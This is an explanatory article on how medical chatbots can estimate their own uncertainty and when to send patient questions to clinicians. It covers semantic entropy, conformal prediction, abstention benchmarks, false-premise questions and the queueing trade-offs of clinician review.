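Patients ask open-ended questions, and token probabilities are harder to interpret for free-text answers than for multiple-choice ones. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that tell a patient to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but split it between "wait two weeks", "after 14 days" and a dozen other phrasings, so each phrasing has a low probability. An answer can also seem more certain than it is when a long run of predictable words obscures a low probability for the one word that matters, such as "two".

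*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several uncertainty signals on 1,810 clinical questions, for which ten open models wrote out their answers in full. Most methods that needed only one answer, including average token probability, did poorly on both ranking and calibration. Some companies also withhold token probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

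### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. A simple version counts how many match. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied to a wide range of questions, first groups the answers by meaning, so that different phrasings of the same advice count as agreement. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

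H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about hair washing five times. Three answers say two weeks in different words, one says three days and one says a month. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

*HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by the highest possible value, which for five answers is ln 5, or 1.61. This puts every score between 0 and 1.

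| Five answers to the same question | Size of groups | Semantic entropy | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say two weeks | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three say two weeks, one three days, one a month | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| All give different times | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 1 |

This version needs only the answers, so it works with models whose token probabilities are hidden. When the probabilities are available, Farquhar and colleagues use them to weight the groups, but the two versions performed about equally well.

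A second program decides whether two answers mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each implies the other. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts answers in any language into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups two answers if the lists' similarity is above 0.75. Either method can group answers wrongly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and reported uncertainty where there was none. With a medical chatbot, the program could miss real uncertainty if it grouped "use the drops twice a day" with "use the drops for two days" because the sentences look alike.

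Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. One question set covered the life sciences, and the rest covered general knowledge and arithmetic. Semantic entropy was also the strongest signal overall in Testoni and Calixto's clinical comparison, but its reliability varied by medical specialty and type of question. A hospital therefore can't assume that a signal tested on heart questions will work as well for its maternity service. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best ranking but some of the worst calibration. In pediatrics, a model with about 89% accuracy was less well calibrated than one with about 85%.

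Chatbot replies often contain several claims, and repeated replies may differ only in which claims they include. To handle this, Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into separate facts, generated questions that each fact would answer, and measured semantic entropy for those questions. This can show which sentence of a reply is doubtful, but it requires many more calls to the model. Semantic entropy is slow even for short answers. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that it took between 10 and 26 seconds per question in tests of four small models, while methods that needed only one answer took about one second.

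### Why a repeated error escapes

Semantic entropy detects answers that change from one attempt to the next. If a hospital document wrongly says that patients can wash their hair after three days, the chatbot will probably answer "three days" all five times, and the score will be 0. The same happens if the model learned a common misconception in training.

Asking a model the same question several times is less likely to reveal an error the more consistently the model makes it. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q on each attempt, the chance that five attempts all give it is q⁵. For an error that appears half the time, that is about 3%, so the test almost always detects some disagreement. The chance rises to 77% for an error that appears 95% of the time and to 95% for one that appears 99% of the time. Asking ten times instead of five lowers the chance from about 3%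 to 0.1% for the first error, but only from 95% to 90% for the last.

Rewording a consistent error also does little to help detect it. *MedHallu* (2025) generated 50 false answers to each medical question, grouped them by meaning, and tested whether language models could tell them from the true answer. False answers with the same meaning tended to either all fool the models or all be detected. The groups that fooled the models were closer in meaning to the truth. For example, if the true answer were "two weeks", "three days" would be closer than "never".

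Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic errors. Catching these errors requires a source that does not share them, such as a different model, a better document or a clinician who checks a sample of confident answers.

### Disagreement between two models

A second model may have learned different things, so its disagreement can reveal an error that the first model repeats every time. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested this idea on 300 patient messages from the website HealthCareMagic. Each model sorted the messages into four levels: self-care, a routine appointment, clinician review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. If two models chose the same level, the simulated system accepted it. Otherwise it sent the message to a human.

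The researchers tried five pairs of models. Depending on the pair, the two models disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of messages, and sending all of those to review would be a heavy workload for any clinic. When the two models agreed, the level they chose was right only 53.8% to 59.9% of the time. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on 128 messages and agreed on 172. About 75 of the agreed levels, a quarter of all the messages, were wrong and would not have been checked by a human.

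At least 59 of the 75 agreed errors were over-triage, since GPT-4o-mini under-triaged only 16 of the 300 messages (5.3%). Over-triage wastes clinicians' time and worries patients, but it is less dangerous than missing an emergency. Agreement was usually right for self-care but only about a quarter of the time for review within 24 to 48 hours. A service could accept agreement on some triage levels and not on others, as Zhou and Li suggest.

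The models were small, and stronger ones might agree correctly more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two researchers, rather than clinicians, set the correct levels. Claude labeled the messages first, and the researchers then reviewed its labels and changed 38% of them, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels. The human review was simulated, with a reviewer who always chose the right level.

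Two models' errors are not fully independent, because the models are trained on much of the same text. If both also use the same hospital document, they can make the same mistake.

### Missing evidence in the knowledge base

A chatbot that answers from approved documents can decline and flag a question when its search finds no answer, a signal that a general chatbot lacks. CataractBot does this. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes this safer refusal as an advantage of retrieving answers from approved sources.

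The signal can mislead because a passage on a similar subject may not support the answer. A search for advice on hair washing may find a passage on face washing, which may give a different waiting time. The passage may also be out of date, or correct for most patients but wrong for one with an infection. A stricter system can test whether the passage implies the answer, much as semantic entropy tests whether two answers imply each other. This test catches claims that the model added, but it cannot detect errors copied from the passage.

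### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones, large enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate. It works most naturally when the possible answers form a fixed list, such as four levels of urgency.

The hospital starts with past messages whose correct level it knows. For each one, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct level from 1:

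score = 1 − probability of the correct level

A high score means that the model gave the correct level a low probability. For a 90% target, the hospital finds the score that 90% of past messages fall at or below. If that score is 0.85, the software keeps every level that scores 0.85 or less for each new message, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a message a 90% probability of needing a routine appointment, the set contains only that level. If it gives another message 45% for review within 24 to 48 hours, 35% for a routine appointment, 12% for self-care and 8% for an emergency, the set contains the first two levels. The system can flag any message whose set contains more than one level.

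The guarantee holds only on average over all messages, and only if new messages resemble the old ones. If 3% of messages are emergencies, the sets could omit the correct level for every emergency and still meet the 90% target. A set with one level can also be wrong. Free-text answers don't come from a fixed list, so researchers have to build a list of possible answers first. Testoni and Calixto sampled 20 answers to each question and matched them to the original exam's options, but a real patient's question doesn't come with options.

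### Why accurate models still fail to abstain

MedAbstain, a benchmark by Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, combines conformal prediction with a direct test of whether models decline to answer. The researchers took exam questions from two collections, MedQA and AMBOSS, and prepared four versions of each:

| Version | Key clinical details | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
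| Original | Present | No |
| Abstention | Present | Yes |
| Perturbed | Removed | No |
| Abstention and perturbed | Removed | Yes |

GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. Human annotators who checked a sample of the altered questions judged that abstaining was the right response to 77.55% of them. The model's abstentions had a precision of 71.43% and a recall of 13.16%, so it failed to abstain in about seven of every eight cases where it should have.

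Most of the questions called for abstention, so a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The precision is therefore weak evidence for Machcha and colleagues' interpretation that the model rarely abstains without need. The sample also seems to have been small, since all three percentages fit a set of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly. The low recall is the more reliable finding, and it agrees with Tahermazandarani and colleagues' result for GPT-5.

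Larger model size and step-by-step reasoning did little to improve abstention. Turning on the "thinking mode" of Qwen models raised accuracy slightly and made them abstain less. Offering an option to abstain increased uncertainty, measured by conformal set size, much more than removing clinical details did, although missing details should matter far more than the list of options. Part of the increase may come from the format, since the model has one more option to spread its probability over.

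A model can be highly accurate on an ordinary exam and still fail to abstain when it should. Every exam question contains the necessary facts and has a right answer, so the model can score well by always choosing the most likely option. When a key detail is missing, the rest of the case still resembles cases in the training data, and one option still looks most likely. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that training mostly on questions with valid answers teaches models to produce one. A hospital that selects a chatbot for its exam scores therefore knows little about whether it will flag the right questions.

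### Questions unlike those the service has seen

A confidence signal that works on familiar questions may fail on unfamiliar ones. Farquhar and colleagues trained a program to predict from a model's internal numbers whether the model's answer was right. The program did worse on question sets that differed from its training set. A service can guard against this by flagging unusual questions regardless of the confidence score.

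Novelty detection usually compares meanings in the same way as a search of the knowledge base, but looks through past questions instead of documents. The software finds the past question most similar to the new one and computes:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the nearest past question

One method flags a question if it differs from the service's existing questions by more than a set limit. A cataract service might have thousands of questions about eye drops and none about flying a glider, so the glider question would go to a clinician.

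A question's distance from past questions measures how unusual it is, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. "Can I use my eye drops tonight?" and "Can I use my father's eye drops tonight?" are close together, but the second may involve the wrong medicine. A routine question full of slang may seem far from every past question. The comparison also depends on the quality of the past answers, since a new question can closely match one that the chatbot got wrong.

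Out-of-scope requests need a separate rule because a general language model can answer them well and with high confidence. An eye hospital's chatbot might give sound advice on an insulin dose that it has no authority to adjust. A list of permitted topics can block such requests, but the system still has to decide whether to refuse them or pass them on. Refusing is risky when the message is vague, like the description of pain that MATRI turned away.

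All the signals described so far can fail when a message is garbled or mistranslated. If translation software turns "I missed my drops" into "I finished my drops", the model may give a correct, consistent and well-supported answer to a question the patient never asked. Novelty detection won't help, because the mistranslation looks like an ordinary message. The system could compare the original with its translation, using a program that represents meaning across languages, and flag the message if the similarity is low, but a single wrong word may not lower it enough. The system can also repeat its interpretation of the question to the patient in their own language before answering, which catches more errors but adds a step.

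### False premises

A patient can write clearly, in familiar words, and still ask the wrong question. For example, someone who finds a small bump under their arm might ask for the best treatment for lymphoma. The model can list the standard treatments accurately every time, so its confidence will be high and its answers will be consistent, even though no one has diagnosed the patient with lymphoma.

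Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected 1,103 real questions of this kind from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians give medical advice. They used GPT-5 to summarize the question the patient asked and the question the clinician answered in each of 33,090 exchanges. If the two differed, GPT-5 also listed the false assumptions the clinician had corrected. A physician checked 300 of the selected exchanges and found that seven did not belong.

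The researchers then gave 100 of the questions to five models and measured whether each reply corrected a false assumption and whether it still gave the advice the patient had asked for.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave the requested advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

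In one example, a 67-year-old woman who took insulin had stubbed her toe, which was now red, and asked how to remove a splinter. Because of her diabetes, she needed someone to examine the foot promptly. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it. In three of ten GPT-5 replies that physicians examined closely, the correction took up at most 5% of the text.

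Even when the researchers supplied the list of false assumptions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the requested advice in 33% of cases and GPT-5 in 60%. Adding passages from medical texts reduced such advice but also made corrections rarer. The share of replies with a correction fell from 88% to 75% for GPT-5 and from 71% to 36% for MedGemma. The search can reinforce a false premise by returning passages that are relevant to the question as asked, such as one about removing splinters.

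GPT-5 was much better at mentioning a false assumption than at withholding the unsafe advice, so a system could have a model check for false assumptions without answering the question. If the model found one, it would flag the question for a clinician, who would decide how to respond. Every question in MedRedFlag contains a false assumption, so the test does not show how often models would flag sound questions by mistake.

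### Asking the patient for missing information

Before answering a question or flagging it for a clinician, a chatbot can ask the patient for missing details. If a patient asks whether they can take ibuprofen, the right answer may depend on their age, other medicines, kidney function or whether they are pregnant. The patient can often supply these details in a minute, while a clinician might take hours to reply and then ask for the same details.

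The system needs to distinguish uncertainty caused by a vague question from uncertainty caused by a gap in the model's knowledge. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes one method, which compares a model's responses to different versions of the same question to help identify whether the uncertainty comes from the wording. Liu and colleagues developed a faster method that uses a probe, a small program that estimates how ambiguous the question is before the model writes an answer.

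They started with clear exam questions and had GPT-4o make vague versions by removing details, using less specific words or adding mild contradictions. When an open model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers found that clear and vague questions produced different patterns in some layers. The probe multiplies each number in the best layer by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

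ambiguity = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers, w the weights, b a constant, and σ the function that maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks for more information. In one example, a user asked how to treat a red, itchy rash on their arm but gave no other details. The question scored 0.82. When the user added that the rash had appeared after they tried a scented lotion, and that it was not painful or spreading, the score fell to 0.39 and the model answered.

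The probe separated clear from vague questions with an AUROC of 0.89 to nearly 1.00 across four small models. Semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62, close to chance. It measures whether answers vary, and a model can give the same generic answer to a vague question every time. The probe took slightly over a second per question, including the time to generate the answer.

Using the probe to decide when to ask for clarification raised the models' accuracy on vague questions by an average of 9.48 percentage points. But no patients took part in this test. Whenever the probe flagged a question as ambiguous, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, as if the patient had supplied exactly the right details. Real patients may misunderstand the request, not know the answer or stop replying. GPT-4o also generated all the vague questions, so the near-perfect scores may partly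 reflect its phrasing. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial models. It also cannot detect false premises, so it may classify "What is the best treatment for my lymphoma?" as clear even if the patient does not have lymphoma.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether models can choose between diagnosing a patient, asking for one more piece of evidence, and deferring to a clinician. They revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic patient cases, which gave 200 states. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra each had to choose without knowing how much evidence remained.

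In 137 of the 200 states, at least two models chose different actions. With three-quarters of the evidence, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases. Qwen asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in half of cases when it had all of it and nothing was left to ask. This disagreement shows that changing the model behind a chatbot can greatly change how many questions reach clinicians, even if the instructions stay the same. The cases came with correct diagnoses but not correct actions, so they can't be used to judge which model chose correctly.

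The researchers then examined whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 states where Qwen asked a question and evidence remained, they compared the effect of the evidence it chose with the effect of a randomly chosen item from the same case. The counts below are derived from the published percentages.

| After one more piece of evidence | Qwen's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 71 | 60 |
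| Correct diagnoses | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 25 | 20 |
| Deferred to a clinician | 34 | 45 |

When Qwen chose which evidence to see, it made 11 more diagnoses than it did with random evidence, six of them right and five wrong. About the same share of its diagnoses were right, 65% with chosen evidence and 67% with random evidence. Yang and Wu consider even the rise in diagnoses inconclusive (p = 0.052), and the rise in correct ones could easily be due to chance.

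They suggest that choosing a useful question and recognizing when the evidence is sufficient are separate abilities. For example, a model might ask about a symptom that fits the diagnosis it already favors, and a "yes" would make that diagnosis look stronger without ruling out the alternatives. Yang and Wu did not test this explanation. They also compared chosen evidence with random evidence only for Qwen, so other models might make better use of the answers.

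They also gave Qwen the same 200 states with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, compared with 78 correct and 30 wrong when it could also ask questions. Adding the option to ask therefore reduced correct diagnoses by 27 and wrong ones by only two, partly because Qwen kept asking when no evidence remained. A chatbot that asks patients for details needs a limit on the number of questions. When it reaches that limit or the patient stops replying, it should send the conversation to a clinician, including whatever details the patient has supplied.

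## Deciding how many questions to send for review

Once every answer has a confidence score, someone has to choose the cut-off below which the system flags a question for review. A higher cut-off leaves fewer errors among the answers that nobody checks, but it sends clinicians more questions, eventually more than they have time to review. The best cut-off therefore depends on how much time clinicians have as well as how accurate the chatbot is.

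### The curve that relates coverage to error

A hospital can test a cut-off on answers that it has already marked right or wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the two formulas:

Coverage = answers at or above the cut-off ÷ all answers

Error rate = wrong answers at or above the cut-off ÷ answers at or above the cut-off

Repeating the calculation for every cut-off gives a curve of error rate against coverage. The error rate falls as coverage falls if the confidence signal is useful, but stays flat if the signal is worthless, in which case sending more questions to clinicians does not make the remaining answers more accurate. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline a case, given the penalties for errors and for declining.

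*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a measured curve for 1,218 test prompts. The error counts in the first and last rows below are calculated from the published rates.

| Answers accepted without review | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

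The least confident fifth of the answers (243) contained 64 of the 89 errors, so reviewing those answers would have been a good use of time. To catch the other 25 errors, reviewers would have had to check another 548 answers.

Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. But a hospital runs at one coverage at a time, so the error rate at that coverage is more useful. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their error rates at the same coverage.

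The basic curve also counts every error equally. *CURA* (2026), which describes a method for predicting patients' risks with language models, plots a version that counts only missed events, such as deaths. It shows the number missed per 1,000 patients against the share of patients the model handles alone.

### Errors and reviewer time in a worked example

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day, and its confidence scores sort the answers into three bands. Each review takes two minutes.

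| Accuracy of the band | Questions | Errors | Review time per error, if reviewers catch every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 14 | 100 minutes |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 65% | 100 | 35 | 6 minutes |

Without review, patients receive 69 wrong answers a day. The next table shows how many remain if reviewers catch every error they see, and if they catch only 30%.

| Bands reviewed | Coverage | Errors left, all caught | Errors left, 30% caught | Review time |
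|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| Lowest | 90% | 34 | 58.5 | 200 minutes |
| Lower two | 70% | 14 | 52.5 | 600 minutes |
| All | 0% | 0 | 48.3 | 2,000 minutes |

The quality of the reviews matters more here than their number. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would need more than four working days of staff time to check every question, and 48 errors would still get through. If reviewers checked only the lowest band but caught every error in it, 34 errors would get through, and the work would take less than half a day.

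One reviewer with 480 minutes can handle 240 cases a day. If the hospital flags the lower two bands, 300 cases arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 600 after ten days. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per day, so a new case would then wait about two and a half working days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that, in general, a cap on review hours does not limit the backlog. The service also has to limit how many cases enter the queue.

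The hospital could instead flag the whole lowest band and only 140 of the 200 questions in the middle band, which would exactly fill the reviewer's day. If the reviewer caught every error in the flagged questions, 20 errors would remain, compared with 14 if the hospital could staff all 300 reviews.

Two minutes is a reasonable guess for a question that needs a written reply. In *Physician Response Time When Communicating With Patients Over the Internet*, Kummervold and Johnsen (2011) timed 14 physicians answering 1,113 messages and found a mean of 2.3 minutes and a median of 2. Capacity depends on the mean, so at 2.3 minutes per case the reviewer would finish about 208 cases instead of 240.

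AI drafts have changed these times only slightly. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that physicians with drafts spent a median of about 31 seconds reading a message and 60 to 71 seconds replying. Before receiving drafts, the group that got them first had spent 26 seconds reading and 70 replying. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a non-English-speaking hospital, clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages and wrote those replies faster, but they spent longer reading and about the same time in their inbox overall. A review that needs only a tap is much quicker. One CataractBot doctor estimated that it takes 20 seconds, and at that rate the same reviewer could check 1,440 answers a day.

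Clinicians may also be able to take far fewer questions than their schedules suggest. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a 107-day trial in which the software sent nurse-midwives 6,915 prompts asking whether they could take a question. They said yes to 1,491, or 22%. By the time their answers arrived, the health workers who had asked the questions had usually found the information elsewhere.

### Why faster handling can lengthen waits

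Even 240 flags a day would be too many for the reviewer in the example. Questions arrive irregularly, so the reviewer is sometimes idle and sometimes behind, and cannot save the idle minutes for later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a reviewer starts on a case:

Average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average handling time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up, and c² measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Suppose c² is 1 and flagged questions arrive at random throughout the reviewer's day. With 200 flags, ρ is 83% and the average wait is 10 minutes. With 228 flags, ρ is 95% and the average wait is 38 minutes. With 240 flags, ρ reaches 100% and the formula no longer gives a finite wait.

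By the same formula, an AI tool can reduce the average handling time and still make people wait longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes a person one hour without AI, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of cases an error escapes the check and later creates extra work, averaging about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The mean falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. Everyone in the queue has to wait while the reviewer handles an occasional long case.

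| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait without AI | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | about equal | about equal |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |

The waits in the table come from putting the example's numbers into the formula. The greater variation outweighs the time saved when the team has time to spare, but the time saved matters more when the team is nearly overloaded. The harm in this example is small because the time saved on handling offsets almost all of the extra waiting. Waiting and handling together never take more than about a minute longer per task with AI.

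The effect could be larger for a health chatbot, where most reviews need only a tap but a few need a phone call or a search through the patient's records. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend recording the full spread of handling times, including later corrections, not just the average. Their model has a single team and uses no real data, so it shows that the effect is possible but can't estimate how common it is.

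### The deferral threshold

The worked example shows what each cut-off costs but not which one to choose. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule by comparing the expected costs of the two choices. If the chatbot's answer goes out unchecked, the expected cost is the cost of an error times the chance of one. If the question goes to a clinician who always answers correctly, the cost is that of one more review. The system should therefore defer when:

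Error cost × (1 − accuracy) > marginal cost of review

Rearranged, this gives an accuracy threshold:

Defer when accuracy < 1 − (marginal cost of review ÷ error cost)

With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. In the worked example, the system would flag the 90% and 65% bands.

The marginal cost includes the clinician's time and the delay that one more case adds to the queue. Suppose each waiting question adds 0.1 to the total cost for every two-minute review that passes. If 149 questions are already waiting and no more arrive, a new one makes the queue one case longer for the next 150 reviews. That adds 15 to the original 5, for a marginal cost of 20, and the threshold falls to 1 − 20/100, or 80%.

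The system would then stop flagging the 90% band, which contains 20 errors a day. With the backlog growing by 60 a day, the queue would reach 149 on the third day.

### How a backlog lowers the safety standard

The threshold in this example fell because the queue grew, not because anyone decided that 80% accuracy was good enough for patients. The same question may therefore get a clinician's answer if a patient asks it on Monday morning but the chatbot's if a patient asks it on Wednesday. The rule is still optimal for the costs that the hospital entered, but those costs allow it to trade accuracy for shorter waits without anyone being told.

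In simulations, Saketos and colleagues kept the model's accuracy and all the costs fixed and varied only how fast the experts worked. When an expert finished each question before the next arrived, the average threshold was 87.5% and the system answered 99.4% of questions correctly, counting the experts' answers. When experts had only a 20% chance of finishing a question in each round, the average threshold was 27% and accuracy fell to 77.1%. The average queue was less than one question long in every case because the system avoided congestion by releasing more of the model's answers, so a manager who watched only the backlog would have missed the drop in accuracy.

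Under this rule, the system can't defer any questions when the queue is full, so it releases even its least reliable answers.

Clinicians may make the same trade themselves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance of an error, and checks it only if the chance is high enough to justify the time:

Minimum risk for a check = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

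When the queue is busy, checking one draft leaves less time for others. In one example, when risky drafts became more common, the minimum chance of error at which the reviewer would check a draft rose from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer skipped drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A question can therefore be in the queue and be recorded as reviewed without being properly checked.

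### Severity, reserved time and a fixed floor

If the hospital assigns the same penalty to every error, a wrong answer about shampoo counts as much as a wrong answer about an infection. Setting separate penalties for minor and serious questions makes a backlog affect the serious ones much less.

| Cost of an error | Threshold when review costs 5 | Threshold when review costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 20% |
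| 100 | 95% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 98% |

The system then has to judge severity from the message before a clinician has seen it, and a mistake can put a dangerous question in the low-severity group. Saketos and colleagues' rule uses only the confidence level, not the text of the question, so a hospital would have to add the severity assessment.

Severity can also determine the order of review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by:

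Review value = chance of error × ease of correction × severity ÷ review cost

A test of the formula used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was enough time to review 144. Ranking answers by the chance of error alone found almost as many wrong answers as the full formula did. But the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors found this way, compared with 102 of those found with the full formula.

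The formula achieved this gain by passing over some serious errors. It left more severity-weighted error unreviewed than the simpler ranking did, and it never selected answers that overstated the scope of the evidence, because those were hard to correct. This could be dangerous for patients. A clinician who can't easily correct an answer can still withdraw it or call the patient, but Park and colleagues' main measure didn't count either action as a benefit. A hospital that uses the formula should probably leave out ease of correction for serious questions.

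Another option is to reserve part of each day's reviews for questions about medicines and infections. If 60 of the 240 daily reviews are set aside, those questions don't wait behind routine ones. But the routine questions wait longer, and so does any serious question that the system fails to recognize. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, models a similar problem. In its simulations of brain scans, AI tools that moved suspected cases of one condition to the front of the radiologist's queue substantially delayed patients with other urgent conditions. Ranking the conditions by urgency generally shortened the wait for the top one more than treating all AI alerts equally, but it delayed the lower-ranked ones further.

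A hospital can also send clinicians a fixed share of questions. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that clinicians should then get the questions on which they are most likely to improve on the chatbot. These may not be the questions on which the chatbot is least accurate. For example, if the chatbot is right 60% of the time on a rare condition and the clinician 65%, review raises accuracy by five percentage points, compared with 14 points if the chatbot is right 85% of the time on wound care and the clinician 99%.

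Wu and colleagues use a running count to keep to the target share of questions sent to clinicians. With a target of 24%, the count rises by 0.76 whenever a clinician gets a question and falls by 0.24 whenever the chatbot does, but never below zero. The software subtracts a penalty proportional to the count from the clinician's expected accuracy, so after several questions go to clinicians, the next is less likely to. This controls the workload over the long run, but in a busy period it again leaves the chatbot with some questions that would otherwise go to a clinician.

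*Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a system that can shorten the review queue by devoting more resources to the chatbot's attempt at a question, which makes the question less likely to need human review. A hospital could do this when the backlog grows, for example by switching to a slower, more accurate model.

The most direct protection is a fixed accuracy floor, below which the system never releases an answer, however long the queue is. With a floor of 95%, the worked example needs 600 minutes of review every day, or one and a quarter reviewers. A hospital with only one reviewer would have to hire help, speed up reviews or accept fewer questions. This makes the staff shortage visible to managers, who can act on it, instead of letting accuracy fall unnoticed. The floor works only if the hospital knows how accurate the answers are at each confidence level.

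### Learning from reviewed answers only

That accuracy is hard to measure in a live service because the hospital learns whether an answer was right only if a clinician reviews it, and only after the question has waited in the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the same problem on social platforms, where human moderators see only the posts that an algorithm sends them.

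A simple system might estimate accuracy at each confidence level by averaging past reviews. Suppose the true accuracy at one level is 70%, but the first three answers reviewed happen to be right. The average is 100%, so the system stops flagging answers at that level. It then gets no more reviews of them and never corrects its estimate.

KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, avoids this by assuming the worst until it has enough evidence. In their experiments, the model answers each question 20 times, and the confidence level is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The algorithm starts by assuming that the accuracy at every level is zero, which favors sending questions to the experts. As reviews come back, it calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the results:

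n × kl(observed accuracy, q) ≤ log T + log log T

Here n is the number of completed reviews at that level, T is the total number of questions the system is expected to handle, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true accuracy of q would explain the observed accuracy. The algorithm uses the smallest q that satisfies the inequality.

If all n reviewed answers were right, the formula simplifies to q = e^(−(log T + log log T)/n). For 100,000 questions, this gives:

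| Reviews, all correct | Accuracy the algorithm assumes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 98.6% |

For each new question, KL-PBD uses these cautious estimates to calculate the marginal cost of review, including future delays, and uses that cost to set the threshold for the current queue. It sends the question for review if the estimate for the question's confidence level is below the threshold. This caution requires many reviews at first. With a threshold of 95%, reviewers would have to find about 270 answers in a row correct at a given confidence level before the system released answers at that level unchecked.

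### Results on medical exam questions

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on MedMCQA, a collection of 187,005 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and on two sets of mathematics problems. Agreement was least informative on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model, Qwen3-4B, was right only 79% of the time and the smaller, Qwen3-0.6B, only 68%. Below full agreement, accuracy hardly changed with the score.

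The researchers measured regret, which is the extra penalty compared with the best policy for someone who knew from the start how accurate answers were at each confidence level. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The table shows the average regret after 100,000 questions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 40 | 75 |
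| KL-PBD | 100 | 106 |
| Same rule, using the average of past reviews | 2,237 | 2,443 |
| Same rule, treating agreement as accuracy | 2,579 | 1,501 |
| Cautious estimates, ignoring the queue | 7,611 | 21,835 |

A regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers in 100,000 questions. The results support both parts of the design, because removing either the caution or the attention to the queue made the regret many times higher. The method that used simple averages was also erratic. In one mathematics test, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and runs that sent fewer questions to the experts generally did worse.

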